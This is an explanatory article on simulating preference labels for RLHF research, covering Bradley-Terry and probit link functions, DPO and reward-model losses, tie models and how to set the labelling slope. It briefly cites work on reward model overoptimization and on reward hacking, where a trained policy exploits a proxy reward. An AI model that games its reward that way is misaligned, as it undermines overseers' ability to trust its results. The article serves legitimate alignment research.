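# Generating synthetic preference labels from reward gaps

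## Rewards, reward gaps and preference labels

Synthetic preference labels are computer-generated judgements about which of two responses is better. Researchers use them in place of human judgements to study how language models and other systems learn preferences. A reward function scores each response, a formula converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that the first response is preferred, and a random draw with that probability sets the label. The settings of this process, especially how steeply the probability rises with the difference, determine how many labels mark the lower-scoring response as preferred and how much a model can learn from the labels.

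Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for fine-tuning language models, uses human judgements of the same form. The data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking one response as preferred. Papers usually write the prompt as $x$ and the responses as $y_1$ and $y_2$, or as $y_w$ and $y_l$ (winner and loser) once they are labelled. A reward model is a network that learns from many such pairs to give any response a single number, higher for responses that people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Developers then train a policy, the language model that writes the responses, to get high scores.

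### Why researchers simulate the labels

Human comparisons take time and money. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of the contractors' time. For the Atari games, 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

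That is little work for one training run, but a study that repeats training at many dataset sizes needs far more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how hard one can optimise a policy against a reward model before the results get worse. They generated 100,000 comparisons. One person labelling these at three to five seconds each would need 83 to 139 hours, and reading two written answers takes longer than watching two short clips.

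Even unlimited labour would not solve a second problem, which is that nobody can look up the true score behind a human choice. Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways of evaluating an agent. If a known reward function generated the preferences, one can add up the reward the trained agent earns. Otherwise, one can only watch the agent and judge whether it does what people wanted.

In a simulation, the experimenter picks a reward function to serve as the ground truth, uses it to produce the labels, and hides its scores from the learner. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states explicitly that its synthetic tests hide the scores in this way. The chosen function is called the gold reward, after the "gold-standard" reward model of Gao and colleagues, which had 6 billion parameters and came from earlier work on human feedback. The models that learned from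 its labels, called proxies, had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate the real case, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. A high score for the proxy in such an experiment means that it recovered the gold model, including any mistakes the gold model makes about human preferences.

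Christiano and colleagues also compared human labels with simulated ones from a synthetic oracle, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On eight robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as the oracle's and equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where humans did clearly better, apparently because their instructions to favour an upright robot turned out to be a useful hint. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer synthetic labels. Each human curve comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average three or five, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Christiano and colleagues credit earlier work on simulated feedback by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who in 2012 drew "synthetic" human feedback from a Bayesian model.

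### From a reward gap to a probability

The standard formula for turning scores into choices is much older than RLHF. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe its original purpose as ranking sports teams. Every team $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and it beats team $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A team of strength 3 therefore beats a team of strength 1 three times out of four. To use scores that may also be negative, one writes each strength as an exponential. For two responses to a prompt this gives

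$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{k\,r(x,y_1)}}{e^{k\,r(x,y_1)} + e^{k\,r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\Delta}} = \sigma(k\Delta).$$

The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the gold reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward gap is $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. The slope $k$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice depends on the gap, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. A function that turns a gap into a probability in this way is called a link function, and the logistic is the most common one. The label probabilities depend only on the scaled gap $k\Delta$. Many papers omit $k$ from the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

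In sport, the randomness comes from good and bad days. For text, Sun and colleagues describe one possible source, which is differences between annotators. Each response has a fixed true score, and each annotator adds a separate personal bias to each score, then always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick $y_1$ is exactly $\sigma(\Delta)$.

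They also point out that RLHF data contain few comparisons per response. A response is typically compared with only one other, once, whereas a public arena that ranks chatbots by the same formula compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. One comparison is too few to estimate a separate strength for each response, so the reward model has to predict the score from the text.

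A small example will serve from here on. One prompt has four responses, with these gold rewards:

| Response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Four responses make six pairs. With $k = 1$ the formula gives:

| Pair | Reward gap Δ | Probability that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.8 | 0.690 |
| AC | 1.1 | 0.750 |
| AD | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| BC | 0.3 | 0.574 |
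| BD | 1.7 | 0.846 |
| CD | 1.4 | 0.802 |

So a simulated annotator would prefer B to C only 57 times in 100, and D to A about 8 times in 100.

Adding a constant to all four scores changes none of this. With 10 added, A and B score 12.0 and 11.2, and the gap is still 0.8. In the formula, the factor $e^{kc}$ for a constant $c$ appears in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator, and cancels:

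$$\frac{e^{k(r_1+c)}}{e^{k(r_1+c)}+e^{k(r_2+c)}} = \frac{e^{k r_1}}{e^{k r_1}+e^{k r_2}}.$$

The constant can differ between prompts, provided that both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions produce the same preference probabilities and the same best policy in the usual RLHF training problem, so this kind of training doesn't need the constant that labels leave out. However, a reward model learned from labels has an arbitrary zero point. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each of their reward models so that the untrained policy's responses scored 0 on average before comparing scores across models.

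Doubling the four scores doubles every gap, which raises the probability that A is preferred to B from 0.690 to 0.832. Doubling $k$ has the same effect on this probability.

Gaps that come from one score per response also have a property that real choices may lack. Going round A, B and C, the gaps are 0.8 from A to B, 0.3 from B to C and −1.1 from C back to A, which add up to zero. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly when their log-odds add up to zero around every such triangle. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which under this model is just the scaled gap.)

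People's choices can violate this condition even when they rank the options consistently. Suppose they choose A over B 69% of the time and B over C 57% of the time. Under the model, they should then choose A over C about 75% of the time. If they choose A over C 90% of the time instead, the order is still A, B, C, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network does not fix this. Labels simulated from a gold reward with the logistic link never have this problem, so a training method can do well on them and still have it with human data.

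### The reward-model loss and the DPO loss

Training a reward model runs the formula in reverse: the labels are given and the scores are unknown. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_w$ is the response labelled as preferred, $y_l$ is the other response, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model with parameters $\phi$. The term inside the logarithm is the model's probability of the observed label. The parameters that minimise the loss are those that make the whole set of labels most probable.

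If a half-trained model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5, its predicted probability that A wins is 62%. The loss is then $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$ if the label favours A and 0.97 if it favours B. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on every pair, which is a useful reference point when reading training curves.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the pairs and skips the separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF problem, which is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a fixed reference model. The best policy for a reward $r$ has a known form:

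$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy $\pi$, let the log-ratio be $h_\pi(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is positive when the policy makes the response more probable than the reference model does. Solving for the reward then gives

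$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is a constant of the kind that drops out of a reward gap. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula, with a slope of 1, yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

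The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole response $y$. The difference in the inner brackets is the log-ratio gap. It measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, than that of the other response. The DPO coefficient $\beta$ multiplies this gap.

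Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio gap is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Suppose the log-probability of A later rises by 2 and that of B falls by 1. The log-ratio gap is then 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy implies a probability of $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$ that A beats B.

Notation in this literature is inconsistent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses $\beta$ in its label formula for the amount of label noise, the inverse of the slope $k$, and later uses it for how strongly a policy favours high scores. Wills and colleagues write the DPO coefficient as $\tau$. Below, $k$ is always the slope used to generate the labels and $\beta$ is always the DPO coefficient. An experimenter can set the two independently, since $k$ belongs to the simulated annotator and $\beta$ to the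 training method.

### The procedure from start to finish

A complete simulation has seven steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from a language model.
2. Score every response with the gold reward.
3. Form pairs of responses to the same prompt and compute each reward gap.
4. Apply the link function to the scaled gap to get a probability.
5. Draw a label with that probability.
6. Train a reward model or a policy on the labels, without the scores.
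7. Compare the trained model with the gold reward on new prompts.

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from a model with 4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. They split the responses to each prompt into 300 pairs, using each response once, which made 300,000 comparisons, and left out pairs of identical texts. In one version of the experiment, they always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. In another, they drew each label once from the Bradley-Terry probability and kept it fixed throughout training. Of the drawn labels, 33.6% favored the lower-scoring response.

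They then trained much smaller reward models on the pairs in a single pass. For the test, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, took the response that the trained model scored highest in groups of various sizes, and looked up its gold score.

Some researchers replace steps 4 and 5 with a simpler rule. Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring option as preferred, as the 2017 oracle had done. Researchers can also skip the draw and train on the probability itself.

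The procedure also works for material other than text. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) applies it to imagined trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that never occurred in a real environment. The reward had no natural scale, so the experimenters scaled it to make the mean preference probability 0.9. Aouad and colleagues instead used the raw reward gaps from their gold model in the formula, and about a third of their labels favored the lower-scored option.

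## Link functions that turn a reward gap into a probability

The logistic function is one of many curves that can serve as a link. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026), a study of win predictions in sport, lists the conditions a link must meet. It must never fall as the gap rises, its values must lie between 0 and 1, and the probabilities at gaps of $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ must sum to 1. Without the last condition, the chance that A beats B would depend on which came first in the pair.

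These conditions leave a lot of room. One way to choose is to ask what kind of annotator each curve describes.

### Noisy scores

The personal biases described earlier are one example of errors in judging the two gold rewards. In general, an annotator perceives scores of $r_1 + e_1$ and $r_2 + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are random, and picks the response with the higher one. The first response wins when $r_1 + e_1 > r_2 + e_2$, which is the same as $e_2 - e_1 < \Delta$. So

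$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Pr(e_2 - e_1 < \Delta) = F(\Delta),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the errors, meaning that $F(t)$ is the probability that the difference falls below $t$. Every assumption about the errors therefore produces its own link.

For the logistic link, the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. Its cumulative distribution function is $G(t) = \exp(-e^{-t/b})$, where $b$ sets the spread. Fix $e_1 = t$ for a moment. The first response then wins if $e_2 < \Delta + t$, which has probability $G(\Delta + t)$. Averaging over all values of $t$, weighted by the Gumbel density $g(t)$, gives

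$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} G(\Delta+t)\,g(t)\,dt.$$

Now substitute $w = e^{-t/b}$. The factor $g(t)\,dt$ becomes $e^{-w}\,dw$ and $G(\Delta+t)$ becomes $\exp(-w\,e^{-\Delta/b})$, so

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-w\,(1+e^{-\Delta/b})}\,dw = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/b}} = \sigma(\Delta/b).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with slope $k = 1/b$. Doubling the spread of the errors halves the slope.

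Only the difference between errors matters, but putting independent Gumbel errors on the individual scores makes every difference logistic and keeps the differences consistent with one another. Sun and colleagues explain why one cannot assume independent logistic differences instead. With three responses, the difference between the first and third errors must equal the first-second difference plus the second-third difference, and a sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic.

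Gaussian errors are easier to handle. If each error has mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, their difference is also Gaussian, with variance $s^2 + s^2 = 2s^2$. Dividing by its standard deviation gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This is the probit link. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the model behind it in 1927, a quarter of a century before Bradley and Terry.

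If the errors shrink to zero, both curves become a step. The probability is 1 for any positive gap, 0 for any negative gap, and 1/2 for a gap of zero. The oracle in Christiano et al. and the labels in Gao et al. followed this rule.

The statistician Hal Stern introduced a family of links that connects these cases. As Yamasaki describes it, two players score points at random, at rates $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$, and the first to reach $m$ points wins. With $m = 1$ this is the logistic link, and as $m$ grows it approaches the step. In the general formula $m$ need not be a whole number, and as it falls to 0 every comparison becomes a coin toss. For the pair AB from the running example, whose gap is 0.8, A wins 69% of the time with $m = 1$, 77% with $m = 2$ and 96% with $m = 10$.

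The two-point link gives the same preference probability as a majority vote among three independent Bradley-Terry annotators, because the first player to two points has won a majority of three possible points.

### Where the logistic and probit links differ

Dividing the scaled gap by about 1.7 before applying $\Phi$ puts the probit on the same scale as the logistic, and the two curves then stay within 0.01 of each other everywhere.

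| Scaled gap kΔ | Logistic | Matched probit | Wrong labels per 1,000, logistic | Wrong labels per 1,000, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.616 | 378 | 384 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 269 | 278 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 119 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 18 | 9 |

The choice between the logistic and probit links hardly matters when the reward gap is small. At a scaled gap of 1, it would take about 9,000 labels for the difference between them to reach two standard errors. At a gap of 4, the probabilities still differ by less than 0.01, but the logistic link produces twice as many wrong labels as the probit. At a gap of 6, the logistic link produces about 25 wrong labels per 10,000 and the probit about 2. The ratio grows because the logistic tail shrinks like $e^{-k\Delta}$, while the Gaussian tail shrinks roughly exponentially in the square of the gap.

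The choice between the two links matters when the dataset contains many large gaps, for example because the experimenter pairs the best of many responses with the worst. It also matters for any training method that is highly sensitive to individual surprising labels. If most scaled gaps are below 2, the two links produce practically the same data.

A link function can have much heavier tails than the logistic. Yamasaki generates test data with a Cauchy link, $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(u) + \frac{1}{2}$, which corresponds to errors that are occasionally very large. Scaled to match the logistic's slope at zero, it still mislabels about 10% of pairs with a reward gap of 4.

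Another way to simulate labeling errors is to add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each gold score before comparing them. For a reward gap $\Delta$, this gives a preference probability of $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$. Because $\Phi(x) \approx \sigma(1.7x)$, this is close to a logistic link with slope $1.7/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.2$.

### What the links assume

The logistic, probit and step links, in the form used so far, share four assumptions. The preference probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Preferences are transitive, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Errors are independent across comparisons. The same slope applies to all annotators and prompts.

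**Only the difference counts.** This requires every response to be equally hard to judge. Thurstone's formula does not need this, and *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) and *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) both give the version with a separate noise level for each response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

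With a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on both scores, the better response wins 92% of the time. If the second response is harder to judge and its standard deviation is 2, the same gap gives a win rate of 69%.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a distribution of quality scores instead of a single score. The preference probability is the chance that a draw from one response's distribution exceeds a draw from the other's. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where the distributions are Gumbel with a fixed shape. Under this model, a response can win most comparisons even when its average score is lower. Suppose 60% of annotators rate a joke 6 and the rest rate it 1, while everyone rates a plain answer 5. The joke averages only 4 but wins 60% of comparisons.

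The underlying preference probabilities are always transitive with a single gold reward, but a mixture of gold rewards can produce a cycle even when no annotator makes an error. For example, if one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

A Bradley-Terry fit to such data still converges. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when preferences are weak, the fit is a least-squares match of score gaps to the annotators' log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted scores therefore depend on which comparisons the data includes. In the earlier example, people choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 57% and A over C 90%. Fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons, the model gives 75%, 63%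 and 84%. Without any comparisons of A and C, it reproduces the first two figures exactly and predicts 75% for the third.

**Independent errors.** An experimenter can draw one error per response and compare the noisy scores, or draw each label separately using the link's probability. Each pair has the same win probability either way, but noisy scores always produce a consistent ranking of A, B and C. With the logistic link and $k = 1$, separate draws produce a cycle in about 20% of cases (0.690 × 0.574 × 0.250 for A over B over C over A, and the same for the reverse cycle). One annotator comparing all three responses in one sitting probably behaves more like the first simulation, and three annotators who each compare one pair more like the second. When every response appears in only one pair, as in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the two methods are equivalent.

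### Slopes that vary between annotators or prompts

Some annotators read carefully and others skim, and some prompts have answers that are easy to check. Suppose half the annotators have a slope of 0.5 and half a slope of 1.5. The average slope is 1, but the average probability is not the one that a slope of 1 would give:

| Reward gap Δ | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1.5 | Average of the two | Single slope of 1 |
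|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.679 | 0.621 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.720 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.842 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 0.939 | 0.982 |

At gaps near zero, the mixture is almost indistinguishable from a single logistic curve with a slope of 1. At a gap of 4, it gives 6.1% wrong labels, compared with 1.8% for that curve, because the careless annotators still make mistakes at gaps where the careful ones almost never do. A single logistic curve would need a slope of 0.94 to match the mixture at a gap of 1, and 0.68 at a gap of 4. As the gap grows, the matching slope falls towards 0.5, the lowest slope in the mixture.

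If a new slope is drawn for each label, the mixture is equivalent to a fixed link with flatter tails, and one label per pair is not enough to show that several slopes were used. This equivalence breaks down when each annotator or prompt has its own slope, because the errors then cluster. For example, if each of the two slopes is assigned to half the prompts, pairs with a gap of 2 have 27% wrong labels on one half and 5% on the other.

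Economists have studied such mixtures since the 1970s under the name of mixed logit. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, brought the idea to preference training. The DPO loss assumes a labelling slope of 1 on a reward that already contains the factor $\beta$, so variation in the slope shows up as variation in $\beta$. *MixDPO* replaces the fixed coefficient with a distribution $p(\beta)$ and averages the probability before taking the logarithm:

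$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma(\beta\,g_\theta)\Big],$$

where $g_\theta$ is the log-ratio gap. One version draws $\beta$ from a log-normal distribution and approximates the inner average with 16 samples per update. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula. The policy and the parameters of the distribution learn together, at 2% and 10% more training time than DPO.

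The experiments used two small language models and three human preference datasets. On PRISM, which has more than 1,500 annotators from varied backgrounds, the gamma version raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate against its starting model from 51.1% to 62.3%, according to an AI judge. The log-normal version reached 59.6%. On Anthropic HH, which came from about 115 annotators, the log-normal version beat DPO by about two points, while the gamma version reached only 58.2%, compared with 69.3% for DPO. The learned variance of $\beta$ shrank faster on Anthropic HH than on the other datasets, as one would expect if its annotators were more alike.

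These win rates are not very stable. The appendix reports a second set of results for the same methods, in which the gamma version's gain on PRISM is 5 points instead of 11 and the log-normal version does worse than DPO on Anthropic HH with Pythia. A log-normal distribution with fixed parameters also beats the learned one in that set, with Pythia on PRISM. The arithmetic of mixtures is a stronger reason to simulate varied slopes than these win rates are.

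*MixDPO* also keeps a single reward and varies only how sharply people respond to it. Imai and colleagues point out that this covers disagreement about how strong a preference is, but not about what makes a response good. To simulate disagreement about what makes a response good, you need several gold rewards.

### Ties

People often have no preference between two responses. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, counted ties in three widely used datasets. GPT-4 gave both responses the same score in 17.0% of pairs in UltraFeedback and 12.1% of pairs in a popular binarized version of it. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots, users declared a tie in 29.4% of conversations. A gold reward model with a continuous output almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so a simulation that should contain ties needs an explicit rule for them.

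P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one in 1967. The annotator declares a winner only if the perceived difference, on the scale of the scaled gap, exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. With logistic noise,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(k\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-k\Delta - \alpha),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Two responses with equal scores tie with probability $\tanh(\alpha/2)$, which is 24% for $\alpha = 0.5$.

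Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement, that allowing ties should leave the odds between the two winners unchanged. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\Delta}+2\nu e^{-k\Delta/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-k\Delta/2}\,P(y_1 \succ y_2).$$

Here $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set both models so that equal responses tie half the time, which means $\alpha = \log 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\nu = 1$. With these values and $k = 1$, three pairs from the running example come out as follows:

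| Pair | Gap Δ | Rao-Kupper: first wins | Tie | Second wins | Davidson: first wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.3 | 0.310 | 0.492 | 0.198 | 0.289 | 0.497 | 0.214 |
| AB | 0.8 | 0.426 | 0.444 | 0.130 | 0.358 | 0.481 | 0.161 |
| AD | 2.5 | 0.802 | 0.171 | 0.027 | 0.604 | 0.346 | 0.050 |

Many developers discard ties, and the models differ in how this affects the remaining labels. Under Davidson's model, A wins 69% of the decided comparisons with B, the same as under Bradley-Terry. Under Rao-Kupper, A wins 77%, because the threshold removes a larger share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones, so discarding ties makes the annotators look more accurate than they are.

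Chen and colleagues tested how tied pairs affect DPO training. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, scored them with an automatic metric, and took the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Ordinary DPO performed worse when they added the tied pairs and labeled one translation in each as the winner. Versions of DPO built on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, trained with the ties, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained without them and stayed closer to the reference model.

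The method in *TODO*, which stands for tie-rank oriented direct preference optimisation, uses the Rao-Kupper threshold too. For a pair with a winner, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta g_\theta - \alpha)$, so the policy has to separate the two responses by more than it would under DPO. For a tie the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{2\alpha}-1}{(1+e^{\beta g_\theta+\alpha})(1+e^{-\beta g_\theta+\alpha})},$$

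which is lowest at $g_\theta = 0$ and so pulls the two log-ratios together. DPO would push one of the responses up and the other down, whichever happened to carry the label.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs, of which 0 to 30% were ties. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, *TODO* scored higher than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. DPO was marginally ahead, at 6.71 against 6.69, for Llama 3-8B with 30% ties. With 20% ties, *TODO* scored 6.41 against DPO's 6.20 for Mistral-7B, and 6.91 against 6.73 for Llama 3-8B. But Mistral-7B did best with no ties, scoring 6.74 with *TODO* and 6.46 with DPO, so part of the advantage must come from the threshold itself and not from learning from ties. Results varied little for thresholds $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5, but at 1.2 training diverged on three of the four datasets.

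### Choosing a link

The logistic link is the sensible default for most simulations. The usual reward-model and DPO losses assume it, so a mismatch between the labels and the loss can't explain a trained model's shortcomings. This is also a weakness, because human labels may not match the loss. Sun and colleagues say the logistic is preferred to the Gaussian in game ratings because it fits the data better and is mathematically convenient. The better fit is some evidence for the logistic link, though it comes from chess rather than written answers.

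The probit is the natural choice when the noise is a sum of many small influences, or when some responses should be harder to judge than others. Repeating an experiment with the probit as a check also takes little extra work. If a finding appears with the logistic link but disappears with the matched probit, it depends on rare mistakes at large gaps, where the experimenter usually knows least about the curve.

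A step link removes random labelling errors, which is useful when studying something else, such as the effect of reward model size. Its labels carry no information about the size of a gap, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 5. Varied slopes suit simulations of a mixed group of annotators, provided each annotator or prompt keeps its own slope. A tie model is worth the extra parameter when the real data contain ties, and the choice between the two tie models matters most if someone will later delete the ties. None of these choices determines how large the slope should be or accounts for accidental labelling errors that occur regardless of the gap.

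With some human labels, one can also estimate the link function. Yamasaki alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the link by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. The algorithm sorts the pairs by gap, starts from the observed share of wins at each gap, and replaces neighbouring values that are in the wrong order with their average until the curve no longer falls anywhere. On data simulated with the Cauchy link, this method usually predicted new results better than a logistic model, but alternating for more than one or two rounds tended to overfit.

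The gold reward model already supplies the scores for preference labels, so only the second half of the method is needed. An experimenter could collect human choices on pairs with known gold reward gaps and fit, just once, an increasing curve from gap to choice probability. Most of the labels should go to pairs with the largest gaps, because the candidate link functions differ there.

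## Setting the slope to reach a chosen error rate

With a logistic link, the experimenter has only the slope $k$ left to choose. The share of wrong labels depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on $k$, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $k$. A slope of 1 is therefore not a neutral default. Suppose one gold reward model gives gaps with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another gives the same scores multiplied by ten, so that its gaps have a standard deviation of 5. If the gaps are Gaussian, a slope of 1 produces about 40% wrong labels with the first model and 11% with the second, although both rank every response in the same order.

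The error rate also depends on the length of the task when labels compare total rewards, because totals grow with the number of steps. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drew binary labels from a Bradley-Terry model of the total discounted reward of whole trajectories. If one trajectory earns 0.01 more per step than another, the gap without discounting is 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 1,000. With $k=1$, the chance of a wrong label falls from 27% to about 1 in 22,000.

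It is therefore better to choose a wrong-label rate first and work out the slope from it.

### Solving for the slope

For $n$ pairs with reward gaps $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$, the expected wrong-label rate is

$$W(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-k\,|\Delta_i|).$$

Each term is the probability of labelling the lower-scoring response as preferred. At $k=0$ every label is a coin toss, so the error rate is 50%. If no gap is exactly zero, the rate falls steadily towards 0 as $k$ grows, so exactly one slope gives each target rate between 0 and 50%.

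For the six pairs in the running example, these are the probabilities of a correct label at three slopes:

| Pair | Gap Δ | k = 0.3 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.8 | 0.560 | 0.690 | 0.917 |
| AC | 1.1 | 0.582 | 0.750 | 0.964 |
| AD | 2.5 | 0.679 | 0.924 | 0.999 |
| BC | 0.3 | 0.522 | 0.574 | 0.711 |
| BD | 1.7 | 0.625 | 0.846 | 0.994 |
| CD | 1.4 | 0.603 | 0.802 | 0.985 |
| Expected wrong labels out of six | | 2.43 | 1.41 | 0.43 |
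| Wrong-label rate | | 40% | 24% | 7% |

The slope changes which pairs get wrong labels as well as how many labels are wrong. At $k=0.3$, errors are common on every pair, and the simulated annotator prefers the worst response to the best 32% of the time. At $k=3$, it makes that mistake about once in every 1,800 labels of that pair, and the closest pair, BC, accounts for two thirds of all expected errors.

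Suppose the target error rate is 20%, or an average of 1.2 wrong labels out of six. A slope of 1 gives too many errors and a slope of 3 too few. Repeatedly halving the interval between them gives error rates of 12.0% at $k=2$, 16.4% at $k=1.5$ and 19.6% at $k=1.25$, and the search settles at $k=1.22$. A computer can do this in moments for a million pairs, and the experimenter doesn't need to draw any labels until the search is finished.

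A slope of 1.22 only works in the units of this particular reward. One can get a slope that carries over to other gold rewards by first dividing every gap by the root mean square gap, which is a good measure of typical gap size. The ordinary standard deviation is less suitable because it subtracts the mean gap, which depends on the arbitrary choice of which response comes first. Here the root mean square is 1.47, so the slope for normalised gaps is $1.22 \times 1.47 = 1.80$. If someone multiplies all the rewards by ten, a normalised slope of 1.80 still gives 20% wrong labels. Papers would be easier to compare if they reported the normalised slope, or the wrong-label rate, next to the raw slope.

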